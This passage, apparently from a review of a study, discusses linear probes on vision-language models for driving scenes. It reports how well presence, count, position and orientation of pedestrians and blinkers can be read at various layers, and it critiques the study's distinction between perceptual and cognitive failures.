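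| Orientation | Is the pedestrian walking left or right? | Poor throughout when averaged over the image |

All these concepts became harder to read as the object moved farther away. Probes trained on simulated images to detect presence and count also usually worked well on real street photographs, so they had not merely learned quirks of the simulator.

The vision encoder's low scores for position and orientation are partly due to the team averaging the representations of all the patches to save storage, which discards each patch's location. When they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, probes on the two best models could read the active blinker at 5 metres with rescaled accuracies of about 85% and 73%. The language model could apparently use the spatial layout of the patches, because the answer became easy to read in its middle layers even from the averaged representations.

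With separate averages, probes could partly read a pedestrian's orientation at 5 metres in the middle of some vision encoders, and they did better with bicycles. But the language model did not turn this information into a direction that a probe could read, although it had done so for the blinkers. Moving representations along the probes' directions could change the models' descriptions of presence, count and position, but not of orientation. The three models with extra training on spatial reasoning or driving showed much the same pattern as the other three.

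Theodoridis and colleagues call a failure perceptual when the needed information is not linearly readable, and cognitive when a probe can read it but the model still answers wrongly. They argue that information in nonlinear form at the last layer cannot affect the output, since only a linear layer follows. This is right for a choice between two answers, such as "left" and "right", because the choice depends on the difference between two logits. The claim is too strong when there are more answers. In the square of animals, we can tell from the predicted animal whether it has stripes, even though no linear probe can read this. When a linear probe fails at an earlier layer, the model may have lost the pedestrian's direction, or it may hold it in a form that only a nonlinear probe could read. The team did not train nonlinear probes to find out which.
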